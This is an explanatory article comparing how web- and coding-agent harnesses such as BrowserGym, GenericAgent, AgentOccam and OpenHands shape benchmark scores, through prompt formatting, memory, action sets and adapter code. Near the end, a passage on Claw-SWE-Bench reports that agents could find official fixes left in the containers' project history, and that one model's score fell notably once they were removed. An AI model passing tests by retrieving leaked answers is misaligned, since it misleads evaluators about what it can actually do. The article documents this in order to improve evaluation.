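# Comparing agent evaluations across harnesses such as BrowserGym and custom frameworks

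## What a harness does, and what is being compared

A web agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks in a web browser, such as filling in a form or looking up an old order. The model only takes in text (and often images) and produces text, so it cannot open a page or press a button itself. The harness, which many researchers call a scaffold, is the software that describes the page to the model, reads the model's reply and passes the requested click or keystroke to the browser. The model and its harness together make up the agent.

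Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent did each one. The result is usually a success rate, the percentage of tasks done, and people tend to quote it as a property of the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. A better score may therefore come from a better model, a better harness, or a model and harness that happen to suit each other.

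### One task, turn by turn

In a simple example task, an agent must find order 412 on an online shop and report its total. The right answer is $84.20. The steps below follow the loop in BrowserGym, an open-source interface between agents and websites from ServiceNow Research. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop. Before the first turn, the task's setup code opens the browser, logs the customer in, loads the shop's front page and returns the instruction.

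1. The environment, meaning the website and the interface to it, returns an observation. This holds the instruction, the open tabs, the page's HTML structure, a screenshot and any error message from the previous action. It also holds the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the page's elements that browsers produce for screen readers. BrowserGym gives every element an identifier, so the link "My Account" might have the number 227.
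2. The harness writes a prompt. It turns the accessibility tree into plain text, perhaps dropping parts of it, and adds the instruction, the list of permitted actions, a format for the reply and some record of earlier turns.
3. The model replies with text, for instance a sentence of reasoning followed by `click("227")`.
4. The harness picks the action out of the reply. BrowserGym converts it into code for Playwright, a browser-automation library, which performs the click.
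5. BrowserGym runs the task's validation code, which returns a reward and a flag for whether the task is over. The agent has not answered yet, so the reward is zero and the loop starts again with the account page.

A few turns later, the browser shows order 412. The model requests an action that sends the user the message "$84.20", and the validation code compares that message with the stored answer. The validation code is the judge here; on other tasks, the judge may be a person or another language model.

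Harnesses can handle even a task this easy in different ways. One harness shows the model only the visible part of the page, so order 412 may be further down, out of view. Another adds a hint that past purchases are under "My Account", which removes most of the searching. A third drops old pages from the prompt, so a model that read the total two turns ago can no longer look it up. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026), a survey of agent design, groups a harness's functions into six categories: observation, context, control, action, state and verification. The order task involves all six, if checking the figure before the agent sends it counts as verification.

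### BrowserGym, AgentLab, GenericAgent and WebArena

Before BrowserGym, web-agent benchmarks had multiplied, each with its own evaluation code. A team that wanted to test its agent on a second benchmark had to install a new setup, adapt the data formats and reconnect the agent by hand. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues argue that this produced "research silos" and made it difficult to compare agents fairly. BrowserGym addresses this by putting six benchmarks behind one interface, so that an agent written for one can run on the others.

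BrowserGym's interface standardizes what an observation contains and provides a default set of actions. Every task consists of setup code and validation code. For each benchmark, BrowserGym also suggests an action set, a number of repetitions per task and a step budget (the maximum number of turns per run), but researchers can change these. It automatically resets a benchmark's websites between agents when the benchmark requires it.

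BrowserGym leaves the prompt and the agent's logic to the user. It provides the page structure and the screenshot almost raw, and the user decides what to filter, how to format it and whether to use the image. The sample program in BrowserGym's *Usage* guide contains the whole loop except for the line that chooses the action, which has only a placeholder and the comment "implement your agent here". Steps 2 and 3 above, and the first half of step 4, belong in that line.

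AgentLab, BrowserGym's companion toolkit, runs many tasks in parallel, restarts those that crash, records software versions and provides a viewer for going through a run step by step. It also supplies ready-made parts for building prompts. Its default agent, GenericAgent, is a harness to which the user adds a model, with switches for reasoning before acting, screenshots, memory and the history of past steps.

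*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites that include a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store's back office. It comes with its own observations, actions, prompts and baseline agents, so it also runs without BrowserGym. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds 532 tasks on the same four sites. The new tasks are more tedious, and many require the agent to remember a lot of information or do sums with it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 42.8 percent of WebArena in the *WebChoreArena* paper's preliminary runs, but at most 6.8 percent of the new tasks.

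The order task could therefore run in GenericAgent on top of BrowserGym, in a custom agent on top of BrowserGym, or in one of WebArena's original agents without BrowserGym. A sentence such as "the model scored 40 percent on BrowserGym" is incomplete because it leaves out both the benchmark and the harness.

A score "on BrowserGym" is hard to interpret unless the benchmark is also named. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues ran GenericAgent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in BrowserGym, and it solved 69.8 percent of MiniWoB, a set of small synthetic pages, but 0.4 percent of the hardest level of WorkArena, a set of office tasks on an enterprise platform. Steel.dev's *Web navigation benchmark* page, part of a vendor's registry, lists BrowserGym itself as a benchmark with a single top score for GPT-4o, although the description on the same page presents it as a framework for several benchmarks.

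The name BrowserGym covers quite different arrangements. Miyai and colleagues list "BrowserGym" as an agent in their results, using code from another research project, Agent Workflow Memory. That code gives the model 15 kinds of action and allows several in one turn. Hugging Face's *BrowserGym Environment* documentation shows BrowserGym connected to a different harness, which gives the model five actions as tools and translates its choices into BrowserGym commands. When Miyai and colleagues replaced the usual action set with one in which the model writes Python code, GPT-5's success rate on 102 WebChoreArena tasks fell from 50.0 to 19.6 percent, although both results could be labelled "GPT-5 on BrowserGym".

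A usable report of a score is longer: the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, in GenericAgent, solved 31.4 percent of WebArena's tasks.

### Comparing models, harnesses and whole agents

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes a benchmark score as B(M, H), the result of model M in harness H. The notation is useful as long as the scores being compared use the same tasks and judge. H has to cover all the software between the model and the websites, so switching from BrowserGym to another interface changes H even if the prompt wording stays the same.

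M can also differ between evaluations that name the same model. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues compared their 31.4 percent for GPT-4o with the 23.5 percent that several of them had obtained in a previous study, using a very similar agent and an older version of the model. They suggest that further training had improved the model's reasoning, or that its training data had included parts of the public benchmark. The settings of a model can also differ between harnesses. Miyai and colleagues kept each harness's existing settings where it had them, so GPT-4o could write up to 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per reply in the BrowserGym harness and up to 128,000 in AgentOccam, a custom harness for WebArena. Settings that come with the harness are best counted as part of H.

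People put three different questions to scores of this kind, and each needs its own pair of scores.

Comparing B(M₁, H) with B(M₂, H) shows which of two models is better in a given harness. The main experiment of Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues has this form. They ran six models in GenericAgent, and on WebArena Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.2 percent and GPT-4o scored 31.4 percent. BrowserGym makes such an experiment far less work, but H is constant because all six models ran in GenericAgent. The result ranks the models only as they perform in GenericAgent. Zhang and colleagues accept this design as valid and likewise limit the ranking to the harness that produced it.

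A developer who has settled on a model and is choosing a harness for it needs B(M, H₁) and B(M, H₂). On WebChoreArena, for example, GPT-5 solved 48.3 percent of the tasks in Miyai and colleagues' BrowserGym harness and 33.1 percent in OpenHands, a more general harness that adds a terminal and a file editor to the browser. This is a good reason to prefer the BrowserGym harness for GPT-5 on these tasks. A weaker model might need a separate test.

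A customer choosing between two finished products cares about the model and harness together, so the relevant comparison is B(M₁, H₁) against B(M₂, H₂), where both may differ. BrowserGym's leaderboard suits this purpose because each entry is an agent, with the base model listed as part of its description. However, such a comparison cannot show how much of a difference in scores is due to the model and how much to the harness. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of long searches on the open web, the best model in GenericAgent reached 6.9 percent when the leading entry on that benchmark's leaderboard was at 27 percent. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues attribute the gap to their harness, which they had not tuned for finding information. That is plausible, but the gap could also arise if the other team had used a better model.

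A common mistake is to compare two whole agents and conclude that one model is better, without mentioning the harnesses. The invented success rates below, in percent, show how misleading this can be.

| | Harness H₁ | Harness H₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Model M₁ | 60 | 45 |
| Model M₂ | 50 | 55 |

Model M₁ leads by 10 points in H₁ and trails by 10 in H₂. This is a ranking reversal, and if these are the true rates, more runs or more tasks would not remove it. M₁ does better in H₁ and M₂ does better in H₂, so the best harness also depends on the model. A customer should buy M₁ in H₁, which has the highest score in the table. But a reader who compares M₁'s score from a paper that used H₂ with M₂'s score from a paper that used H₁ will see 45 against 50 and conclude that M₂ is the stronger model. Averaging over the two harnesses does not produce a ranking either, because both models average 52.5.

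The gap between M₁ and M₂ moves by 20 points, from +10 in H₁ to −10 in H₂, so the harness does not add or subtract the same number of points for every model. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the harness's effect on the score depends on the model. An interaction doesn't always reverse a ranking. If M₂ had scored 43 in H₂, M₁'s lead would have shrunk from 10 points to 2, but M₁ would still be ahead in both harnesses.

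Zhang and colleagues describe one way an interaction can arise. A harness that makes the model check its own work helps a model that is often confidently wrong more than it helps a cautious one. In the order task, the first model might report the subtotal of order 412 instead of the total, and the required check of the page would catch the error. The cautious model would already have the right figure, so the check would only add a turn. Model rankings do reverse in real results, though sometimes by small margins. On WebChoreArena, Miyai and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 in AgentOccam but 0.6 points lower in their BrowserGym harness.

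## How the harness builds the prompt

In step 2 of the loop, the harness prepares everything the model will see. Harnesses format the same page very differently, cut what doesn't fit, keep some information from earlier turns, and may add advice for the model. Any of these choices can change the success rate even if the model stays the same.

### What BrowserGym supplies and what it leaves open

BrowserGym supplies the page source (the HTML), the accessibility tree and the screenshot. For each element, it also gives the rectangle the element occupies on the screen and how much of the element is visible, from 0 to 1. It marks which elements to outline if the harness uses Set-of-Marks, a technique that draws numbered boxes over a screenshot so that the model can refer to "box 14". BrowserGym also lists the address and title of every open tab. It provides the instruction twice, as a goal and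 as a chat message, because developers of older agents did not plan for a chat.

The harness selects and formats this information for the prompt. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues provide optional helper functions that turn the accessibility tree into basic text. Their GenericAgent has 13 switches for the observation alone. For their main experiment, they switched on the accessibility tree, tags for visible and clickable elements, the latest error message, the list of past actions and the model's past reasoning. They left out the page source and used screenshots only on VisualWebArena, a benchmark whose tasks involve pictures.

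GenericAgent may be set up differently from one study to another. AgentLab's documentation lists the page source and screenshot as on by default and past reasoning as off, while the published experiment used the opposite setting for all three. Two papers that both correctly report using GenericAgent may therefore have used quite different prompts.

The input format can determine whether a task is possible. Miyai and colleagues sorted the 532 WebChoreArena tasks by the input they require. Either format is enough for 451 of them, 69 need the accessibility tree, and 12 need a screenshot. On one shop page, a product's rating looks like four stars out of five, or 80 out of 100, but the accessibility tree gives the true value, 78. In the store's back office, some review stars are shown only as icons and do not appear in the tree. If a harness provided only screenshots, even a perfect model could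 solve the 69 tasks that need the tree, 13 percent of the benchmark, only by luck.

### Fitting the prompt to a limit

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues report web pages with accessibility trees of more than 100,000 tokens and page sources of more than a million. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, and researchers who train small open models often work with windows as small as 8,000 tokens. The simplest remedy is to cut off the end of the prompt, but that usually removes the examples that show the model how to format its reply, and without them it may produce actions that the harness cannot read.

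AgentLab's alternative is called dynamic prompting, and it works as follows.

1. The harness builds the prompt from separate components: the goal, the observation, the history of earlier steps, the list of actions and one or two examples of a correct reply. The switches determine what each component contains.
2. It joins the components and compares their length with a limit. The sample agent in the BrowserGym paper has a limit of 40,000 tokens.
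3. If the prompt is too long, the harness asks every component to shrink. Each one has its own rule. By default, the history drops some of its steps and the page loses text from the bottom.
4. The harness measures the prompt again and repeats step 3 until the prompt fits. The documentation of AgentLab sets the default maximum at 20 rounds.

Researchers can replace any of these rules, and other projects have adopted the method with changes. OpenHands, the general harness that Miyai and colleagues also tested, has a browsing agent with a nearly identical routine, but the version that All Hands documents sets the limit in characters. A token limit and a character limit cut the same page at different points. Even the same token limit may cut a page differently for two models if the harness counts with each model's own tokenizer.

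Cutting a page from the bottom is reasonable when the important content comes first, but it is a poor rule for long lists. If order 412 is the oldest of sixty orders listed newest first, the cut removes it, and the model will report that the order doesn't exist.

### One product page in two formats

A harness can also rewrite the page so that less of it has to be cut. The following example is invented, but its page sizes are close to averages from WebArena's simulated shop. A product page for a desk lamp has a menu, a price, a table of specifications and a dozen customer reviews. The task is to count the reviewers who say the switch broke, and the correct answer is three.

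As plain accessibility-tree text, one row of the specifications table looks like this:

```
[310] table 'More Information'
  [311] row 'Cord length 1.8 m'
    [312] rowheader 'Cord length'
      StaticText 'Cord length'
    [313] gridcell '1.8 m'
      StaticText '1.8 m'
```

A harness that converts tables to Markdown, a light text format, writes the same content as:

```
More Information
| Cord length | 1.8 m |
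```

The tree version takes roughly 75 tokens and the Markdown version about 12. The full page takes about 3,100 tokens as a tree and about 1,700 as Markdown. The percentage reduction is smaller for the full page because the reviews are ordinary prose, which neither format can compress much.

Suppose the model has an 8,000-token window and the instructions, actions and history leave 2,500 tokens for the page. The rewritten page fits, but the tree doesn't, so the harness removes the tree's last 600 tokens, which include the third complaint about the switch. The model correctly counts the complaints left in the prompt and answers "two". The judge marks the answer wrong, and the result table records a failure for the model.

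### AgentOccam's prompt and its ablation

The averages behind the example come from *AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a WebArena harness based on the idea that page descriptions should resemble the text models have learned from. AgentOccam loads the whole page instead of scrolling, then simplifies it by merging links with text labels that repeat their names and converting tables and lists to Markdown. On shop pages, this cut the average observation from 3,148 to 1,723 tokens.

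AgentOccam also trims earlier pages. With every action, the model lists the numbers of the elements that matter for the task, which Yang and colleagues call pivotal nodes. In later prompts, the harness keeps only those elements and their parents, siblings and children in the page's tree. The model can also divide its task into a tree of plans. When it opens a new plan, the harness leaves out the steps from earlier plans.

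To find out which of these changes mattered, they ran an ablation, adding the changes one at a time to WebArena's own baseline agent. They tested two models on 190 WebArena tasks, and the success rates are in percent.

| Harness | GPT-4-Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena's baseline agent | 14.2 | 11.6 |
| + revised action list | 25.8 | 23.2 |
| + no scrolling, whole page shown | 30.0 | 24.2 |
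| + simplified page text | 34.7 | 30.0 |
| + selected elements from earlier pages | 36.8 | 32.1 |
| + planning, with history filtered by plan | 44.2 | 33.7 |

The complete AgentOccam harness raised GPT-4-Turbo's success rate across the full set of 812 tasks from 16.5 percent with the baseline agent to 43.1 percent. The revised action list brought the largest single gain for both models, but most of GPT-4-Turbo's improvement came from later changes, mainly to what the model reads.

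GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini were 2.6 points apart in the baseline agent and 10.5 points apart in the full AgentOccam, so whether they look nearly equal depends on the harness. Much of the difference comes from the planning step, which added 7.4 points for GPT-4-Turbo and 1.6 for Gemini. Gemini gained less even though it used the step more, opening or abandoning plans 102 times, compared with 15 for GPT-4-Turbo.

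The smaller steps in the table should be read cautiously, because each task ran only once and a gain of 2.1 points is four tasks out of 190. The size of each step also depends on the order of the changes, since simplifying the page helps more once the harness shows the whole page. Results on individual sites also varied a lot. When Yang and colleagues simplified the page text, GPT-4-Turbo went from 15 to 9 solved tasks out of 41 on the code-hosting site, then returned to 15 after the next change. Simplification can evidently remove or obscure useful information, although with so few tasks some of the swing may be chance.

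Both models date from 2024. Newer ones cope better with long, cluttered input, so the same trimming may help them less. AgentOccam no longer outperforms the BrowserGym harness on WebChoreArena when both use GPT-5. I therefore consider the ablation good evidence that page format can matter a great deal, but weak evidence of how much it matters for a current model.

### What the agent remembers

Old pages would soon fill the prompt, so harnesses usually drop them and keep a shorter record. GenericAgent, as Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues configured it, keeps the list of past actions and everything the model wrote while reasoning, so a number from an old page stays in the prompt only if the model wrote it down.

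This kind of history can also preserve mistakes. In one of their office tasks, the agent had to order six laptops. GPT-4o tried to set the quantity by clicking "6" in a drop-down menu, which did not work. On the next turn, the prompt included GPT-4o's earlier reasoning, and the model concluded that the quantity was now six and ordered a single laptop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed the same task in the same harness.

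In the BrowserGym harness that Miyai and colleagues used for WebChoreArena, the model's reply at each turn can include a memory entry alongside its reasoning and action, and the harness copies all earlier entries into the next prompt. AgentOccam has no separate memory field. It carries over the model's reason for each action and the page elements the model highlighted, or a short description of the page if the highlighted part is too long. To store an exact figure reliably, the model has to use a turn for a `note` action.

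WebChoreArena's Massive Memory tasks require the agent to collect a lot of information from pages, such as every review score in a product category. Miyai and colleagues found that the BrowserGym harness did better than AgentOccam on these tasks, and they attribute this to the memory entries. The two harnesses also differ in their actions, planning and model settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory.

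Another test by Miyai and colleagues makes the explanation more believable. They told GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that a scratchpad page was available for notes and ran 169 memory-heavy tasks with and without it. GPT-5 used the scratchpad in 12 tasks and Gemini in 29. With the scratchpad, GPT-5's success rate went from 50.3 to 47.9 percent and Gemini's from 35.5 to 38.5, which they regard as no real effect. Models seem to make little use of a memory that takes extra steps to reach. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-Turbo also rarely used AgentOccam's `note` action, writing 197 notes over 812 WebArena tasks.

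### Shortening old results in a coding agent

The best-controlled experiment on how a harness handles history comes from coding, where long files and test logs cause agents the same problem that pages cause web agents. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two configurations of one harness, Yuj, while keeping the model, tasks, tools and context window fixed.

In the control configuration, the model receives the whole conversation in order, and the run stops when the conversation no longer fits in the context window. The treatment configuration differs in three ways.

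- Once the prompt fills half the window, the harness shortens old tool results, meaning the output of earlier commands and file reads. The newest four stay complete. Older ones keep their beginning and end, and the permitted length halves each time their age doubles.
- A simple program looks for stalled work, such as a command that keeps failing in the same way or repeated reading without any edit. When it finds a pattern of this kind, the harness tells the model to try something else.
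- The harness corrects or blocks a few predictable mistakes in commands.

The main test used 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that the agent must fix so that hidden tests pass. The agent ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, with a context window of only 20,480 tokens and a limit of 480 seconds per attempt. It solved 43 tasks (25 percent) in the control configuration and 72 (43 percent) in the treatment. Lewis then ran three other models without retuning anything.

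| Model | Solved, control | Solved, treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 43 | 72 |
| Qwen3.8 | 32 | 54 |
| Devstral | 22 | 53 |
| Nemotron | 16 | 25 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. Qwen3.8 leads Devstral by ten tasks in the control and by one in the treatment. Devstral solved 53 tasks in the treatment and Qwen3.6 solved 43 in the control, so someone who took these two figures from separate papers would wrongly rank Devstral above Qwen3.6.

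The effect depended on the size of the context window. With a window of 43,008 tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 76 tasks in the control and 87 in the treatment. With 262,144 tokens, where almost no run reached the limit, it solved 102 and 101. Results were similar on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Out of 316 tasks, the control solved 31 and the treatment 72 in a tight window, compared with 101 and 99 in the wide one. Shortening alone will probably not help much when the model has ample room.

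Lewis ran each task only once per configuration, so some differences in outcome could be due to chance. Liu and Han (2026) found in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that swapping coding harnesses changes about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same harness does. But chance should flip tasks about equally in both directions. In the tight window, the treatment alone solved 34 tasks and the control alone solved 5, which is far too lopsided for chance. In the wide window, the counts were 9 and 10, which reruns might produce.

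It is less clear which part of the treatment helped. Shortening probably did more than the warnings about stalled work, since it occurred in 140 of the 169 runs and the warnings in only 31. But the harness also rewrote commands in 117 runs, and Lewis did not test the parts separately. The control is also hard on the model because it ends the run when the context window is full. A harness that had the model summarize its old results might have closed much of the gap, but the experiment did not include one.

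Web agents can reach the same limit quickly. The back-office pages in AgentOccam averaged about 5,400 tokens before simplification, so four pages of that length would exceed a 20,480-token window.

### Tips about the website

Some harnesses add knowledge the model could not get from the current page. For WebChoreArena, Miyai and colleagues gave both of their main harnesses a list of tips for each site, with the same content as the tips OpenAI used to run its computer-using agent on WebArena. The lists contain 25 tips in all, including the "My Account" hint from the order task and the user's name on the code-hosting site. Others explain the benchmark's wording, for example that an order counts as "out of delivery" when its status is "processing".

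One of the shop tips tells the model not to send an email when the task says to draft one. Yang and colleagues explain that WebArena checks the text in the unsent form, and sending the email empties the form, so the agent fails. Every capable model they tried would send the email unless the prompt told it not to. Two equally able models will therefore get different results on this task if only one is given the tip.

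Tips in the prompt can help on some sites and hurt on others. Yang and colleagues added 14 hand-written WebArena strategies from SteP, an earlier harness, to AgentOccam. GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 40.6 to 46.5 percent on the shop but fell from 45.6 to 36.3 percent in the back office and from 61.3 to 50.9 percent on the forum. Overall, it fell by two points. On one forum task, the advice to look at the alphabetical list of forums, which is much like advice in OpenAI's list, made the agent repeatedly leave a suitable forum.

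A reader cannot correct for tips by subtracting a few points, because their effect varies by site and can raise or lower scores. Miyai and colleagues' two harnesses are comparable in this respect because both had the list of tips. They report no run without the list, so its effect on their scores is unknown. The settings that Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues published for GenericAgent include no site tips, so GPT-4o's 31.4 percent on WebArena should not be compared with a score from a harness that had them.

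## How the model's output becomes a browser action

In step 4 of the loop, the harness turns the model's reply into a browser action. Harnesses accept actions in different forms, and each form requires the model to know different things and fails in different ways.

### One click in four forms

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues give several ways to click the "Upvote" button on a forum post with 17,705 votes. The first three requests below are theirs, with the Python version condensed to one line. The last is a sketch of how a coding agent might request the same click from a Playwright server.

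```
click("169")

mouse_click(x=121, y=197)

page.locator("form").filter(has_text="17705").get_by_role("button").first.click()

browser_click {"element": "Upvote button", "ref": "e169"}
```

`click("169")` uses the identifier that BrowserGym attached to the button. The model has to copy the number from the right line of the accessibility tree, but it doesn't need to know where the button is on the screen. An identifier is only reliable for the page it came from. If the model copies 169 from an earlier page in its history, the number may now belong to a different element, which then gets clicked without any error. Playwright does raise an error instead of clicking when something covers the button, as in the BrowserGym paper's example of an agent trying to click "Google Search" behind a menu of suggestions.

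Screen coordinates work for anything visible, including drawings and maps that have no useful entry in the accessibility tree. However, the model must locate the button in the screenshot to within a few pixels. If the harness shrank the screenshot first, it must scale the coordinates back up. A click that is slightly too low may land on the downvote arrow, and a click on a covered button lands on whatever covers it. The model gets no error message in these cases because the browser has carried out the click as specified.

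The Python request is a small program that looks for a form containing "17705" and clicks the first button in it. It relies on the vote count being inside a form and the upvote button coming before the downvote button. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues point out that such code often depends on knowledge of the page's HTML, and a harness that sends only the accessibility tree leaves out much of that HTML. The code can also contain errors. Their JavaScript version of this click, as printed, would stop with an error because it calls `find` on the result of `querySelectorAll`, which has no such method. Another danger is that the harness runs a program nobody has checked. The advantage of code is that it can do a lot in one turn, such as looping through 40 forum posts and adding up their comments, which is a typical WebChoreArena task.

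Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can control a browser through a separate program. In the last request, that program is a Playwright server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to models. The model returns a tool name and arguments as structured data, and the server finds the element, clicks it and returns a result. The `ref` is another identifier, which the model copies from the server's page description, so it can also be out of date. The model must use the tool's exact name and fill in the required fields, and it may have to request a fresh page description before acting.

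*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) used both identifiers and a Playwright server on a benchmark of 300 tasks across 20 self-hosted applications. GenericAgent clicked by BrowserGym identifier, while three coding harnesses (OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code) worked through the server. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 48.0 percent of the tasks in OpenCode and 30.3 percent in GenericAgent. This gap does not isolate the effect of the action format, because the server also supplied the page descriptions and the coding harnesses have their own tools and routines. GenericAgent also passed audio and video to Gemini directly, whereas OpenCode gave it transcripts and still frames. Kerboua and colleagues warn that differences between their agents cannot generally be attributed to the model or the harness alone.

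### BrowserGym's action mapping

Every BrowserGym action is ultimately Python code with access to a Playwright page. Researchers can let the model write that code itself, or they can use an action mapping, a function that takes the action the model requested and returns the Python code to execute. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues describe a default mapping for BrowserGym's ordinary actions, which they call high-level actions. It handles the upvote click as follows.

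1. A method named `describe()` produces a text that lists the available actions and explains how to use them. The harness puts this text in the prompt.
2. The model replies, and the harness extracts `click("169")` from the reply.
3. A second method, `to_python_code()`, parses the request and returns Playwright code that finds element 169 and clicks it.
4. BrowserGym runs the code.

If the model writes `tap("169")`, which is not on the list, the conversion in step 3 fails. BrowserGym catches the error and includes its message in the next observation, and nothing happens in the browser. Errors that Playwright raises in step 4 reach the model the same way. BrowserGym does not detect when a valid request names the wrong element.

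BrowserGym generates the action description and the parser from the same Python object, so they match. A custom harness with a hand-written action list can have mismatches between the two. For example, if its prompt offers `select("169", "6")` but its parser only recognizes `select_option`, a model that follows the prompt will fail whenever it tries to use a drop-down menu, and those failures will count against the model.

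Researchers can also write their own mapping, for example one that accepts actions as JSON or short commands. This makes BrowserGym well suited to testing action formats, because a researcher could change only the mapping and the description in the prompt, and leave the page text, browser code and judge unchanged.

BrowserGym also suggests different action sets for different benchmarks. The MiniWoB set, for instance, leaves out the actions for opening and closing tabs because MiniWoB tasks need only one tab. A phrase like "the standard BrowserGym actions" therefore doesn't fully specify which actions a model could take.

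### Fifteen actions and eight

The two main harnesses that Miyai and colleagues ran on WebChoreArena offer quite different actions.

| Purpose | BrowserGym harness | AgentOccam |
|---|---|---|
| Using page elements | `click`, `fill`, `hover`, `select_option` | `click`, `type` |
| Keys and scrolling | `press`, `scroll` | none |
| Tabs | `tab_focus`, `new_tab`, `tab_close` | none |
| Moving between pages | `go_back`, `go_forward`, `goto` | `go_back`, `go_home` |
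| Finishing | `send_msg_to_user`, `report_infeasible` | `stop` |
| Waiting | `noop` | none |
| Notes and plans | none | `note`, `branch`, `prune` |

Only four of AgentOccam's eight actions operate the browser. Three manage the model's notes and plans, and `stop` delivers the answer. Some of the browser actions that AgentOccam omits are unnecessary. For example, it doesn't need `scroll` because it shows the model the whole page.

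Other missing actions can limit the agent. Without `goto`, the model cannot open a page directly by its address. Without tab actions, it cannot keep one site open while it looks something up on another, which matters most for tasks that span several sites. One of the shop tips that Miyai and colleagues gave to both harnesses is that hovering over the top menu reveals the subcategories, but AgentOccam has no `hover` action.

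A short action list also gives the model fewer wrong actions to choose from, which may partly explain why the revised list helped so much in the AgentOccam ablation.

The harnesses also count actions differently. Miyai and colleagues allowed 50 steps per task in both, but the BrowserGym harness accepts several actions in one step and AgentOccam accepts only one. An agent filling in a form with a name, an address and a phone number could use one step in the BrowserGym harness but would need three in AgentOccam. The same 50-step limit therefore allows more browser actions in the BrowserGym harness.

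Combining actions is also riskier, because the model chooses later actions before seeing the effects of earlier ones. If it outputs actions to type a query and then click the search button, typing may open a list of suggestions that covers the button and makes the click fail. An agent that takes one action per step would see the list before choosing its next action.

### Replacing the actions with Python

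GPT-5's score on WebChoreArena fell from 50.0 to 19.6 percent when Miyai and colleagues had it write Python code instead of choosing from the 15 actions. The table below breaks down the drop by site, with their percentages converted into numbers of solved tasks.

| Site | Tasks | Ordinary actions | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 25 | 11 | 5 |
| Store back office | 29 | 17 | 5 |
| Forum | 20 | 8 | 5 |
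| Code hosting | 28 | 15 | 5 |
| All | 102 | 51 | 20 |

The overall gap is probably not due to chance. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the 30-point difference is nearly five times its standard error. The three-task difference on the forum could easily be luck, but the Python version did worse on all four sites. For GPT-5 in this harness, the form of the actions can account for more than half of the successes.

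This experiment is too limited to show that web agents should not write code. Miyai and colleagues ran it as a preliminary test to choose which agents to study, and tried the Python version with only one model. They report final scores without breaking down the failures. GPT-5 may have written code that crashed, targeted the wrong elements because it didn't know the page's HTML, or tried to do too much before checking the result. Each problem has a different remedy, such as better examples in the prompt or more of the page source. A fair test of code as an action format would give the Python version that help, repeat the runs and include a second model.

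### Errors in the adapter

An adapter is the code that connects a harness to a benchmark. It starts the harness in the benchmark's environment, passes on the task and delivers the result in the form the judge expects. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) connected OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, to 350 software-repair tasks in eight programming languages. Using the same model, GLM 5.1, OpenClaw solved 67 tasks (19.1 percent) with a minimal adapter and 257 (73.4 percent) with a full one.

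The judge for these tasks accepts only a patch, a text that lists exactly which lines to remove and add. The minimal adapter sends the problem to OpenClaw inside the task's container, blocks network lookups that would be unfair, and asks the model to write the patch in its final reply. A wrong line number or a missing final line break can make a patch unusable. On 69.1 percent of the tasks, the judge could not apply the patch to the code, so it never tested whether the repair worked.

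The full adapter does much more of the work.

- It puts the code in a fixed folder, resets it to the version the problem refers to and removes later versions from the project's history.
- It sends a standard prompt that tells the model to edit the files in that folder and leave the tests alone.
- When the run ends, even through a timeout or an error, it creates the patch itself by comparing the edited files with the originals.
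- It removes session files and other leftovers that would contaminate the patch.

With this adapter, fewer than 1.5 percent of the patches failed to apply. The model now only had to repair the code, and the adapter handled the format.

A rough estimate from the published figures suggests that most of the 54-point gap came from patches the judge could not use. With the minimal adapter, about 108 tasks had no failed patch, and OpenClaw solved 67 of them, or 62 percent. With the full adapter, it solved about 74 percent of such tasks. The estimate is imperfect because easy problems tend to need short patches, which are less likely to contain formatting errors. Zheng and colleagues also changed several things at once and ran each version only once, and they caution against reading the comparison as a test of any single component.

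The gap is still much larger than the differences between properly connected harnesses. Zheng and colleagues ran GLM 5.1 in five harnesses with full adapters, and the scores ranged from 60.9 to 73.4 percent. An evaluator who hastily wrote an adapter for a new harness could easily conclude that the harness was the worst of the group.

Adapter errors can also raise scores. Some containers still held later versions of the code, including the official fixes, and an agent could find them by searching the project's history. When Zheng and colleagues removed these versions, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 84.7 to 76.7 percent on the 300 affected tasks, while GPT 5.5's changed by about a point or less. An evaluator who missed this leak would have overrated one model far more than the other. The minimal adapter did not remove the later versions, so it scored low despite this possible help.

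Web benchmarks have the same weakness. The order task requires the answer as a chat message, but a custom harness may end its run with ordinary text or with AgentOccam's `stop` action. The adapter must then convert that output into a chat message, or the agent will score zero even if it found the right total.

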